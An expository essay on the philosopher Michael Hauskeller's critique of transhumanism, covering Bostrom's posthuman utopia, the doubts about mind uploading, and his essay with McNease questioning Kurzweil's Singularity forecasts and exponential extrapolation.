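# Michael Hauskeller on the Singularity and Superintelligence

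## Who Hauskeller is and what he means by myth

Michael Hauskeller is a professor of philosophy at the University of Liverpool. Since 2007 he has studied transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. He argues that transhumanists persuade people largely through stories, many of them very old, about what human beings are and what would make their lives good. Some transhumanists expect people to merge with computers, or expect computers to become so intelligent that human history as we know it ends. These are among the boldest transhumanist hopes.

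Hauskeller moved to Britain in 2003, according to his author page, The Conversation's *Michael Hauskeller*. He was teaching at the University of Exeter when his main book on transhumanism, *Mythologies of Transhumanism*, came out in 2016. He told Jones (2018), in *Researcher in Focus*, that he had joined Liverpool as head of philosophy in January 2018. According to his staff page, the University of Liverpool's *Michael Hauskeller*, he has published more than 15 papers and five books on human enhancement, the project of improving human bodies and minds with technology. The other books he wrote alone are *Better Humans?* (2013) and *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* (2014).

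Since 2017 he has written mostly about meaning in life, which he regards as a continuation of his earlier work. He had come to think that people disagree about enhancement mainly because they have different ideas of what makes life worth living. For instance, he finds that supporters of radical life extension tend to think death takes away life's meaning, while opponents tend to think life would lose its meaning without death. He also says he has little interest in questions of what is permissible, because people who argue about them are really arguing about who they want to be. A philosopher with that outlook will naturally ask what idea of a good life is behind a technological forecast, and will be less interested in checking the forecast.

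### Transhumanism, the posthuman and superintelligence

Scholars date the transhumanist movement differently. *Cosmos-politanism*, an essay on its political ideas, begins with the early twentieth century, while Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, places the movement's main origin in 1960s California.

A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. Many transhumanists hope to become posthuman. Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* distinguishes the posthuman from the transhuman, an intermediate form between the two. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with David Pearce and Anders Sandberg. He has argued that many people would be better off as posthumans.

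A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. An enhanced person or a computer that was never a person might become one. Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, would blur the distinction between the two. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a procedure in 1988, in which the main step is scanning the brain.

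Krüger wants to reserve the word "transhumanism" for people who want to improve human beings. He calls Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "technological posthumanists" because they expect artificial intelligence to replace humans as the carrier of evolution. Most writers call both groups transhumanists. Krüger's distinction is still useful because defending the wish for a longer and healthier life takes quite different arguments from defending the expectation that machines will succeed us.

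### Three ideas called the Singularity

In the loose, common meaning of the term, the Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes the world so radically that life afterwards is hard or impossible to foresee. The term covers three separate ideas, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted into schools of thought in a short essay (Yudkowsky, 2007). The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, pairs each school with a leading figure.

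Kurzweil represents accelerating progress. He popularised the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he set its date at 2045. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress is exponential because each advance speeds up the next. Yudkowsky distinguishes a modest version of this idea from a strong one. The modest version is that people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. The strong version is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can extend to estimate when particular technologies will arrive.

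The idea of a horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who in 1983 compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Astronomers cannot observe anything past a black hole's event horizon, and Vinge thought that we cannot know what minds greater than ours would do. Krüger reports that Vinge dated the event to between 2005 and 2030, even though he thought the world after it was unknowable. Vinge thought it could come about through computers, networks that wake up, links between brains and machines, or biological improvement of humans. The last two are enhancement projects of the kind Hauskeller studies.

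The third idea, the intelligence explosion, goes back to a 1965 essay by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good expected the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or speeds up chip production, and considers how far each could drive progress on its own.

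One of these ideas can be true while another is false. Technology might advance exponentially for a century without any machine designing its successor, and an intelligence explosion might follow a long period of slow, irregular progress. The strong version of accelerating progress is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's horizon, because a forecaster who extends a curve past 2045 claims to know something about a world that Vinge thought unknowable. Evidence for one idea is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. A chart of computing speeds is evidence about acceleration, but not about whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves or whether life afterwards will be good.

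Writers have mixed the ideas from the beginning. In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about both ever faster technical progress and a "singularity" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Hauskeller's 2017 essay on the subject, *Will Technology Help Us Transcend the Human Condition?*, written with Kyle McNease and published in The Philosophers' Magazine, draws on all three ideas.

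### Definitions that persuade

Hauskeller worked out his idea of myth in *Making Sense of What We Are* (2009), a paper on what makes us human that came some years before his book on transhumanism. In it, he denies that what makes us human is a question of fact, though most people take it for one.

Hauskeller begins by arguing that a single speaker can misuse the word "human" but the whole community of speakers cannot, because their shared practice gives the word its meaning. He relies on John Locke's distinction between a thing's real essence, the hidden property that makes it what it is, and its nominal essence, the general idea to which people attach the name. If scientists one day discovered the real essence of humanity, we would learn nothing new if it matched our idea and would refuse to accept it if it didn't. So only the nominal essence is of any use, and it changes over time. Enhanced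 people of the future might regard themselves as human and us as "pre-human", and Hauskeller thinks no neutral observer could say which side was right.

Yet people do care who counts as human. Hauskeller thinks this is because "human" is normally a title of honour as well as a description. He compares it with "art". Someone who asks whether a puzzling canvas is art usually wants to know whether it is any good. Similarly, people who argue over when human life begins are arguing over whether abortion is permissible, and people who ask whether a mouse with some human cells is "partly human" want to know how to treat it.

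Hauskeller takes the idea of a persuasive definition from the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson. A speaker who offers one gives a familiar word new content but keeps its emotional charge, and so redirects people's interests. An example is defining "true courage" as the readiness to admit mistakes. Hauskeller holds that definitions of the human are usually persuasive definitions.

His best evidence is a comparison between definitions of man that caught on and those that did not. James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's biographer, defined man as the cooking animal, because no beast is a cook. Plato defined man as the featherless two-legged animal. Aristotle's definition of man as the rational animal is no more accurate, because some humans are not rational and the rest are rational only part of the time. Yet philosophers have repeated Aristotle's definition for more than two thousand years and treated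 the other two as jokes. Hauskeller thinks this is because rationality, unlike cooking, seems to give us a special worth. Immanuel Kant went further. He made autonomy, the ability to act purely out of respect for the moral law, the mark of humanity, while admitting that we cannot know whether any human being has ever acted that way.

A definition of this sort describes what humans ought to become, and Hauskeller calls such definitions "miniature utopias". He draws a consequence that leads to transhumanism. If we define ourselves as rational and autonomous, then future enhanced beings who are more rational and autonomous than we are could claim, by our own definition, to be the first true humans.

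When Hauskeller calls human nature a myth, he means that anyone who defines the human tells a story about how humans should live, not that humans have nothing in common. He thinks people who deny that human nature exists tell such a story too. The Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, for example, held that man has no fixed nature and concluded that we should design ourselves. Hauskeller finds a similar idea in the biotechnology advocate Gregory Stock, who wants us to "seize control of our evolutionary future". In the dispute over sociobiology, some people stress our likeness to apes and others our difference from them. In Hauskeller's view, both groups are choosing an image of humanity to identify with, and the likenesses and differences are equally real.

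Hauskeller's argument may depend on which definitions he chooses to count. He says that every "seriously proposed" definition promotes a view of how humans should live, but one of his reasons for not taking Boswell's seriously is that it promotes none. He also concedes that people can use "human" as a plain description, and he does so himself when he treats the species as a network of organisms that reproduce with one another. Still, it seems safe to make the narrower claim that more facts about the species will rarely settle a disagreement about what is *essentially* human.

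### From argument to story

In *Mythologies of Transhumanism*, Hauskeller (2016) extends this idea from definitions to arguments in general. He uses "mythology" to mean telling stories that have deep cultural or spiritual significance and that explain and justify a practice, whether people already follow it or only wish to. The word combines the Greek *mythos* (story) and *logos* (reasoned argument). Historians often describe the growth of philosophy as a move from *mythos* to *logos*, and the title of his introduction, "From Logos to Mythos", reverses the direction. He holds that the move from *mythos* to *logos* can never be complete, because arguments get their "direction and purpose" from stories.

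The book therefore argues that transhumanist arguments depend on the credibility of the stories around them, and that philosophers who debate only the arguments miss what makes them plausible. In "Prometheus Unbound", a 2009 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Hauskeller observes that advocates of enhancement tend to see themselves as the rational side and to accuse their opponents of relying on mere religious faith and old taboos. The book's thesis also answers this accusation, because if all philosophies rest on stories, neither side can claim to do without them.

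Hauskeller opens with a questionnaire from a *Guardian* magazine in which well-known people say what superpower they would like. The singer Tom Jones and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum chose immortality, David Cameron and Nick Clegg chose teleporting, and Margaret Atwood chose flying. He sees these as old dreams that now fit naturally into transhumanism.

His next example is *Superhuman*, an exhibition on enhancement that he visited in 2012 at the Wellcome Collection in London. Its curator suggested in the brochure that the desire to improve ourselves may be what makes us human. Hauskeller says that nothing on display supported this suggestion and nothing could have refuted it. It served to make radical enhancement look like a continuation of spectacles and running shoes. He counters with what he openly calls an "alternative myth", taken from a television advertisement for that summer's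 Paralympic Games. The advertisement presented disabled athletes as "superhumans", and he takes from it the lesson that strength lies in facing limits with resolve and courage, which is nearly the opposite of having no limits.

Hauskeller follows the theologian Neil Gillman, for whom myths "can neither be verified nor falsified" and people can only challenge one with another. This leaves it unclear how a reader should choose between the exhibition's story and the advertisement's. The definition also fits some transhumanist beliefs much better than others. No experiment could refute the belief that self-improvement is the essence of humanity, but people can check Kurzweil's date of 2045 when the year comes. A hope can also be mythical in Hauskeller's sense and still come true. His thesis is therefore stronger when applied to transhumanists' claims that a certain future would be *good* than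 to their predictions that it will *happen*.

The book is mostly about the human body and its improvement. The chapters after the introduction are "Anxious Dreams of a Better World", "Birds Don't Fly", "Shitting Ducks", "Stealing Fire from the Gods (and the Weak)", "Fixing the Animal", "The Disease of Being Human", "The Unfairness of Nature", "Gods Rather than Cyborgs" and "Automatic Sweethearts". The themes in the publisher's summary are transhumanism as a form of utopia, stories of human nature, the spread of the enhancement project into mainstream culture, and the drive to upgrade from flesh to machine. An apparently provisional chapter list on the site of the bookseller Lehmanns also includes the enhancement of love, morality and animals.

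None of the ten titles mentions the Singularity. Hauskeller's fullest known discussion of it is his 2017 essay with McNease, which discusses Kurzweil by name. His paper *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012) examines Bostrom's vision of posthuman life.

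## Bostrom's posthuman life and the hope of merging with machines

### What Bostrom promises

Bostrom describes posthuman life most vividly in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short work of fiction. The narrator is a posthuman who writes to present-day humans, signs off as the reader's "Possible Future Self" and asks for help in coming to exist.

The posthuman first asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or in conversation with friends, and how quickly ordinary life covered it over. The posthuman says that such a moment resembles posthuman life only as the word "sun" written in yellow ink resembles the sun. To reach that life, humans must carry out three transformations. First, they must secure life by defeating disease and ageing, and eventually by moving their minds to "more durable media". Second, they must expand their minds beyond those of any human genius and also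 gain new sensibilities, since there may be kinds of value that we cannot perceive, as a deaf person cannot hear music. Third, they must remove the sources of suffering in the brain, so that they take pleasure in everything they do.

Bostrom also includes warnings in the letter, at least in its 2020 version. The posthuman fears that the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in people, offers no blueprint, and advises humans to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well. Hauskeller, who quotes from a differently worded 2010 version, does not discuss any such warnings.

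In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, Hauskeller discusses the letter alongside another of Bostrom's essays, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". In that essay, the reader has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, and listens to music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak, the bland recorded music played in lifts and shops. Hauskeller finds the same tone in other writing. David Pearce expects technology to abolish suffering within about a thousand years, and a 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce predicted that the convergence of new technologies would bring world peace and "a golden age of prosperity".

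### Cockaigne, the Golden Age and alchemy

The Land of Cockaigne is a country of medieval legend where food and drink rain from the sky, people sleep with whomever they like without shame, and nobody falls ill or dies. Hauskeller thinks the posthuman future would fulfill much the same wishes: pleasure, youth and freedom from every restriction. He also finds these wishes in the Greek poet Hesiod's account of a Golden Age, when the first humans had no hard work, grief or miserable old age, and the land produced food on its own.

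Bostrom values intelligence at least as much as pleasure, but it plays little part in these stories, so Hauskeller turns to the alchemists. They expected wisdom, wealth and immortality to come together, and hoped that the Philosopher's Stone would both turn common metal into gold and serve as the Elixir of Life. They justified their work with a theory of nature, going back roughly to Aristotle, that everything strives towards its own perfect state. On this view, lead strives to become gold as an acorn strives to become an oak, so an alchemist who transmutes lead is helping it reach its perfect state.

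Hauskeller sees the same theory in Bostrom's talk of growing up. Bostrom compares humans to children and posthumans to adults, and says that with enhancement we could "truly grow up". But children normally become adults, whereas no human has ever become posthuman. The comparison works only if posthumanity is the natural goal of human beings. The letter supports Hauskeller's reading. It likens the reader to a seed and the posthuman to the flower, and the posthuman urges humans to become "fully what you now are only in hope and potential". Bostrom could drop the metaphor and argue that posthuman life would be better for whoever lived it, but he would then have to show this, which the metaphor allows him to assume.

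Hauskeller also traces a more recent line of descent. Classic utopian writers such as Thomas More wanted to reorganise society and left the human condition roughly as it was. Francis Bacon changed this in *New Atlantis* (1627). The scientists on his fictional island have foods that toughen the body, revive animals that seem dead and create new mixtures of species to learn what they might do to human beings. In 1795 the Marquis de Condorcet wondered how far people could go if they improved human nature itself, and whether they might conquer death. Hauskeller concludes that the ambition came before the science, and that scientists supply the means to ends that come from elsewhere.

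### How the imagery affects the argument

In the second half of the paper Hauskeller asks whether any of this matters. He readily grants that dreams of a better world have driven progress, and he says that there is nothing wrong with dreaming of one. His complaint is about what the dreams do inside an argument that advocates present as pure reason. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The case for radical enhancement presumes that the results will be wonderful.
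2. We know very little about what posthuman life would be like.
3. Images from old myths fill the gap and make the wonderful results seem certain.
4. So the case deserves less weight than its advocates give it.

For the first step, Hauskeller's best example is the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Agar set aside the precautionary principle, the rule that we should avoid actions that could be disastrous, because he thought the potential benefits of enhancement were comparable to the "nearly infinite" harms that opponents feared. He needed the benefits to be enormous, since ordinary ones would not have justified the risk. By 2010 he had come to accept the principle.

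Bostrom largely concedes the second step, because his posthuman keeps saying that human words cannot describe posthuman experience. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, goes further than Hauskeller and argues that nobody can make enough sense of posthumanity for it to have any moral force.

Hauskeller explains the third step using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between statements that describe the world and utterances, such as promises and orders, that aim to change it. He thinks accounts of posthuman life look like descriptions but work as both orders to help bring that life about and promises of a reward for doing so. Aubrey de Grey, for example, who campaigns for research on ageing, promises an "endless summer" of youth and asks his readers to lobby politicians and donate to his foundation.

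Hauskeller mentions two further effects. If posthumanity is our natural destination, we will get there anyway and need not ask whether we want to. And the brighter the future looks, the duller the present seems. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal philosopher John Danaher takes Hauskeller to be worried here less about posthuman life itself than about the drive for enhancement, which makes people lose their appreciation of good things they already have. This worry seems weaker than the main argument. Better music would leave Mozart's as good as now. Listeners might enjoy Mozart less, but that is a psychological prediction, and Hauskeller gives no evidence for it.

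### Does an old origin count against a hope?

People dreamed of flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, so the age of a dream does not show that it is false. Hauskeller's use of Bacon supports this objection, because he remarks how closely the achievements of Bacon's islanders resemble what scientists now do or try to do. Transhumanists also acknowledge that their ideas have a long history. Bostrom (2005) opens *A History of Transhumanist Thought* by calling the desire for new capacities as old as our species. He agrees with Hauskeller that the wish is ancient, but they draw different conclusions from this.

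Hauskeller's conclusion survives the objection because he claims only that the arguments deserve less weight, not that the hope is false. The origins of a belief can affect how much weight it deserves. Suppose a patient is sure that a new drug works, then realises that she wants so badly to recover that she would have been just as sure of a useless one. The drug may still work, but her confidence is no longer a reason to take it. If people believe in posthuman bliss because the story is old and attractive, their belief is poor evidence that the bliss is possible. This removes a reason for enhancement but gives no reason against it. We know as little about how posthuman life might be bad as about how it might be good.

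As a reason against it, Hauskeller adds that radical transformations are typically dangerous, citing the disasters of the twentieth century, when powerful rulers tried to impose their ideal societies. Those disasters are good evidence of what happens when a state forces a utopia on its people, but much weaker evidence of what happens when patients choose a treatment and can stop taking it.

The evidence needed to restore the lost weight depends on the promise. The wish to avoid cancer or heart failure does not depend on the appeal of Cockaigne, and a trial of a drug that kept old people healthy for longer would be good evidence for that part of Bostrom's programme. For better memory or intelligence, researchers could follow people with modest enhancements for some decades and see whether their lives went better. For lasting joy, they could study people who are unusually happy by temperament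 and check whether their judgement or attachments suffer. Each result would support the next step more than the whole programme, so people would have to keep collecting evidence as they went.

Bostrom does offer one piece of evidence, the reader's own best moments. They show that life can be far better than it usually is, but not that it could be better than those moments or that anyone could sustain them. Hauskeller's discount should therefore be very large for the 170-year-old with the incomparable music and close to zero for the cure of a disease.

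Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, would object to an earlier step in the argument, because he denies that transhumanism is utopian. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, reports that More associates utopia with a static goal or an ideal of perfection, and prefers his own word "extropia" for an endless movement towards a goal that always stays distant. But extropia fits well with H. G. Wells's claim, which Hauskeller had already quoted, that a modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent.

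Hauskeller's own definition of utopia, dreams of a better or perfect world, has the opposite fault of being too broad, since it covers even a campaign for clean water. The label matters little, though, because the four steps don't need the word "utopia". Unlike More, Danaher (2023) argues in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* that transhumanists should embrace utopianism.

### From holy spirits to software

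Hesiod says that the golden generation became holy spirits after they died. Hauskeller thinks people who hope to upload their minds want the same thing, and that Hesiod's spirits have returned as the "spiritual machines" in the title of Kurzweil's 1999 book. The parallel is imperfect, because Hesiod's people died first and uploaders hope not to die. Hauskeller discussed whether uploading would save them in another paper of the same year.

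In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) begins with devices that already replace or bypass parts of the body, such as pacemakers, cochlear implants and a brain implant that lets paralysed patients control a computer. In the section "Messy Bodies", he argues that enthusiasts see these as first steps towards getting rid of the body, which they regard as dirty, unreliable and eventually lethal. A more durable body would not be enough, since any particular body can fail, so they want to become programs that can run on whatever hardware is available.

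The usual proposal is to scan a brain, build a software model that works the same way, and run it. Hauskeller raises several doubts about this, each of which remains even if the one before it is groundless.

The model might not be conscious. The proposal assumes some form of functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how the parts of a brain interact and not on what they are made of. Ned Block pointed out that if this is true, the population of China could produce a mind by following instructions that mimic a brain's workings. Hauskeller thinks this looks absurd but doesn't refute functionalism. He calls the matter an empirical question that we can settle only by building such a model and seeing what happens. That seems too hopeful, because an exact functional copy would do and say whatever the original would, including report that it was conscious, whether or not it was.

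A conscious model might still have different experiences from the original. Hauskeller cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a modern author writes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word but mean something different. He infers that identical structure does not guarantee identical content. But the two texts differ in meaning because different people wrote them in different centuries, whereas a copy of a scanned brain would retain the traces of its owner's whole history. Hauskeller allows that the mismatch is "perhaps unlikely", but he has shown that it is conceivable, so similar experience is an assumption rather than a known result.

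His third doubt, the most serious for anyone who wants to live forever, is that the copy might be exactly like the original person and still be someone else. A defender could answer that two copies of *Ulysses* contain the same novel, so one mind could exist in two places. Hauskeller replies that a novel needs a reader. Two people absorbed in reading the same page at the same pace might have identical thoughts for a while, but they would still be two people.

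Hauskeller also suspects that even a successful upload would preserve only a "stripped-down, rudimentary self", because we know and love people through their bodies, down to the way they sip their tea.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Some supporters of merger avoid the problem of copies by proposing to change the brain gradually. Kurzweil imagines a man called Jack, who gets cochlear implants, then implants for vision and memory, and finally has his brain scanned and replaced with electronics. His friends recognise him after every operation, and Kurzweil sees no point at which he stops being Jack.

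Danaher (2013), in *Can we upload our minds?*, sets out a more careful version, in which artificial neurons replace natural ones one at a time. Someone with artificial limbs is obviously still the same person. Someone with artificial eyes and ears presumably is too, and someone with a few artificial neurons probably is as well. If the person survives each of these changes, it would be odd for the last one to destroy them.

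Hauskeller thinks that arguments of this form are always fallacious. Removing one grain of sand never seems to abolish a heap, but after enough removals there is no heap. Cooling water by one degree usually leaves it liquid, but at freezing point it turns to ice. He suggests that the self could likewise survive many replacements and then disappear at some critical point. Water suits his argument better than the heap does, because he holds that someone either is the same self or is not, whereas what we call a heap is partly up to us.

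Danaher accepts that these examples refute the general rule that a series of harmless steps must add up to a harmless change, but he denies that they rule out gradual replacement of the brain. The body replaces most of its cells over time without producing a new person, although it does not seem to replace all neurons. Danaher argues that one would have to regard certain brain cells as "magical" to think that gradual replacement could never work. He would not bet on surviving an upload by copying, but adds that a dying person would have nothing to lose.

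The comparison with water also has a weakness that Danaher doesn't mention. Physicists can explain why water freezes, and anyone can see the ice, but Hauskeller names no mechanism that would make a self vanish at a certain number of artificial neurons. If the new neurons did exactly the work of the old ones, the person's behaviour would not change, so nobody watching could tell that the self had vanished.

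Hauskeller makes a better argument in his conclusion. He says the final step differs from the earlier ones because it copies the self, while they only preserved it through changes. This is a good reply to Kurzweil, since Jack's last operation is a scan, but it does not apply to Danaher's version, in which nobody copies anything.

Although gradual replacement is a good defence of merging with machines, it does little to support the digital immortality that uploaders want. It still relies on the functionalist assumption that an artificial neuron preserves everything that matters for experience. It would also produce a single artificial brain in one place, which an accident could destroy. To keep a backup or travel through a network, the owner would have to make a copy, which again raises the question of whether the copy is the same person.

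### The wish to escape the body

Seven years later, Hauskeller (2019) offered an explanation of why anyone would want to leave the body behind. In *Ephemeroi*, named after a Greek term for humans as beings that live only for a day, he argues that transhumanism is a reaction to vulnerability. Bodies break and age, memories fail, and love makes us depend on what happens to other people. He thinks transhumanists want to be rid of all this because they feel this vulnerability more keenly than others do.

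He illustrates the feeling with Tolstoy's novella *The Death of Ivan Ilych*. Most of us know that we will die just as we know that the King of Sweden will die, as an instance of a general rule. The dying Ivan is horrified to discover that *he* will die. Hauskeller thinks transhumanists live with something like this horror while they are still healthy. He compares them to a pampered child who complains that life is unfair, and calls their rejection of weakness a greater weakness. He recommends "poise", his translation of a term used by his former teacher Gernot Böhme, which means the courage to live with the risk of being hurt and to stay mindful of the suffering of others. He argues that vulnerability connects people and that life could not be an adventure if we had nothing to lose.

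Hauskeller bases this diagnosis on transhumanist rhetoric and on his own attempt to imagine how transhumanists feel. He admits that one of his descriptions is "a cheap shot". Even if he is right about the motive, a frightened person can have good reason to be afraid. His use of Tolstoy also weakens his case, because on his own reading Ivan grasps a truth that everyone around him evades. Transhumanists who share Ivan's horror may therefore be seeing their situation more clearly than the rest of us. Hauskeller could answer that the wisest people see it just as clearly and accept it. But his claim that people have always lived with mortality "just fine" is hard to reconcile with Ivan's despair, and with the patients in the same essay who die alone in the French hospital where George Orwell lay ill in 1929.

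Hauskeller's interest in the value of vulnerability is part of his wider concern with meaning in life. Drew Chastain reviewed *Mythologies of Transhumanism* in the journal *Ethical Perspectives* under the title *Leaving well enough alone* (2018). Hauskeller titled his short reply *Radical human enhancement and the quest for a meaningful life* (2018).

His point about adventure is weaker against Bostrom than it first seems, because people who never aged could still die in accidents, lose friends and fail at what they cared about. Bostrom's posthuman calls death the darkness that "ultimately surrounds all life", and asks only that humans keep pushing the risk back. The objection applies more directly to people who hope to upload themselves, because a mind with backup copies would come closest to having nothing to lose.

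## Kurzweil's Singularity and the evidence for it

Kurzweil gives dates for the Singularity and supports them with charts and a mathematical model, so readers can check his predictions against evidence. They cannot do this with Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", whose posthuman narrator never says when posthumans will arrive.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which people use each generation of tools to build the next. He estimates that the overall rate of progress is doubling about every ten years. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

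Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 bought. That number grew exponentially and at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil explains the growth of computing power with a simple model. The power of computers per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building them, and engineers learn at a rate proportional to the power of their existing computers. If W is their knowledge, then dW/dt = kW, which is the equation for exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, W grows faster still. The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge always helps in the same proportion. If the equation were dW/dt = kW^p instead,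 a p below 1 would mean that each discovery makes the next one relatively harder and growth falls behind any exponential, while a p above 1 would mean that W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects.

Kurzweil agrees that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens. He expected Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end by 2019. But he thought a new kind of computing would then take over, as had already happened at least four times since the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. His case for continued exponential growth therefore depends partly on the assumption that a successor will always turn up, which for computing rests on those few past cases. The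 historian Michael Bess objects that such growth is unsustainable in practice. In *Appendix L*, he projects Kurzweil's ever shorter doubling times forward and finds that they soon lead to absurdity. Kurzweil answers that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain growth for a century or more.

Kurzweil used this model to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. He cautioned that capacity is not enough, since a machine also needs the right software. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier dates of 2029 for AI that matches humans and 2045 for the Singularity.

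### A blank that people fill

In their essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Hauskeller and McNease make two separate arguments against confidence in Kurzweil's predictions, one about what comes after the Singularity and the other about whether it will come.

They argue that we need observed data and some fixed parameters to say how probable an outcome is. But the Singularity is supposed to make the world radically different from everything we have known, so we cannot assume that anything will carry over. We might merge with machines and become immortal, or the machines might enslave or destroy us, and nobody can say which is more likely. The future beyond the Singularity is "a perfect blank", like death, and people project onto it whatever they like. Hauskeller makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, that attractive images fill a gap in our knowledge.

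The argument is strong against anyone who says both that literally anything might happen and that it will be wonderful. But it works only if the Singularity is a horizon, and Kurzweil denies that it is. He holds that growth rates will stay finite, that there will be no break in the mathematical sense, and that we have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to say meaningful things about life afterwards. For example, he expects that most experience will take place in virtual reality and that superhuman intelligences will serve the humans who remain biological. These predictions may be poor, but a critic has to examine them to show that. Kurzweil invites the objection, however, by also calling the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

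We could know something about an intelligence explosion too, because it is a process with a mechanism and people can study the machines that would start it. Even beyond Vinge's horizon, any machine would presumably still need energy and obey the laws of physics. Hauskeller and McNease go further than they need to when they deny "any continuity whatsoever", since their conclusion would follow from the weaker claim that we know too little to tell good outcomes from bad.

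They apply the argument to fear as well as hope. If nobody can assign probabilities to what follows the Singularity, anyone who is certain that superintelligent machines will wipe us out is also projecting.

### Two ways of expecting more of the same

Kurzweil criticizes most people for taking an "intuitive linear" view, expecting change to continue at the speed they are used to. Hauskeller and McNease reply that forecasters who expect exponential growth reason in much the same way. They too assume that tomorrow will be like today, in that growth will still be exponential.

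Written as formulas, the two expectations are:

- linear: x(t) = x₀ + ct
- exponential: x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here x₀ is the starting amount and x(t) is the amount after t years. The linear forecaster holds c, the amount added each year, constant. The exponential forecaster holds d, the time the total takes to double, constant. Both measure a number in the past and apply it to the future. Kurzweil lets d shrink, but he relies on it shrinking in a regular way, so he also projects a past pattern into the future.

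The human genome project is the essay's main example of how much linear and exponential forecasts can differ. According to Hauskeller and McNease, scientists had completed one ten-thousandth of the genome after the first year. At a constant pace, they would have needed 10,000 years to finish. If the completed share doubled every year, they would have needed just over 14 years, close to the 13 the project actually took.

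| Year | Share done at a constant pace | Share done with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 5.12% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 81.92% |

Accounts of the genome project story differ. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that critics had expected the work to take "thousands of years" at the original speed. According to the Long Now Foundation's account of a talk he gave in 2005, sceptics at year ten thought they were being proved right. The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* starts the doubling from 1 percent, which passes 100 percent after seven more doublings. This is compatible with Hauskeller and McNease's starting figure of one ten-thousandth, which yearly doubling would raise to 1 percent in the eighth year. But they give no source for that figure, and the real project did not follow such a smooth curve. It began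 in 1990, and its leaders announced a working draft of most of the genome in June 2000, when yearly doubling would have produced only about a twentieth of it.

Hauskeller and McNease also say that people originally expected the project to take at least 100 years, but its planners scheduled 15. The planners allowed for faster sequencing from the start, and their estimate was off by only two years. The example therefore shows that some sceptics thought linearly, but it doesn't show that experts in general did.

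### What the comparison proves

The exponential forecast can be better than the linear one even though, as Hauskeller and McNease rightly say, nobody can be certain that growth will stay exponential. Every forecast, even that the sun will rise, assumes that something will stay the same, and some of these assumptions have far more evidence behind them than others. In the table, the two forecasts agree for the first two years, but by year five the exponential one is three times the linear one, and anyone with the records could see which was more accurate.

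S-curves pose a harder problem for Kurzweil. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling grows at 99 percent of its original rate, and at 10 percent it grows at 90 percent. At either point, an observer with slightly noisy data would mistake the curve for a pure exponential. The bend becomes obvious only around the halfway point, where the rate has dropped by half. A long run of exponential growth is therefore good evidence that growth will continue for a while, but poor evidence about when it will stop.

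The same difficulty arises with the best-known chart of recent AI progress, maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. With data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

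### What Hauskeller and McNease concede

The essay is much friendlier to Kurzweil than Hauskeller's other writing on transhumanism would suggest. It says that believing in a law of accelerating returns "does not seem unreasonable", and gives its own evidence for the law. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, losing one game. Experts had not expected this for at least another decade. An updated version then beat a team of five champions.

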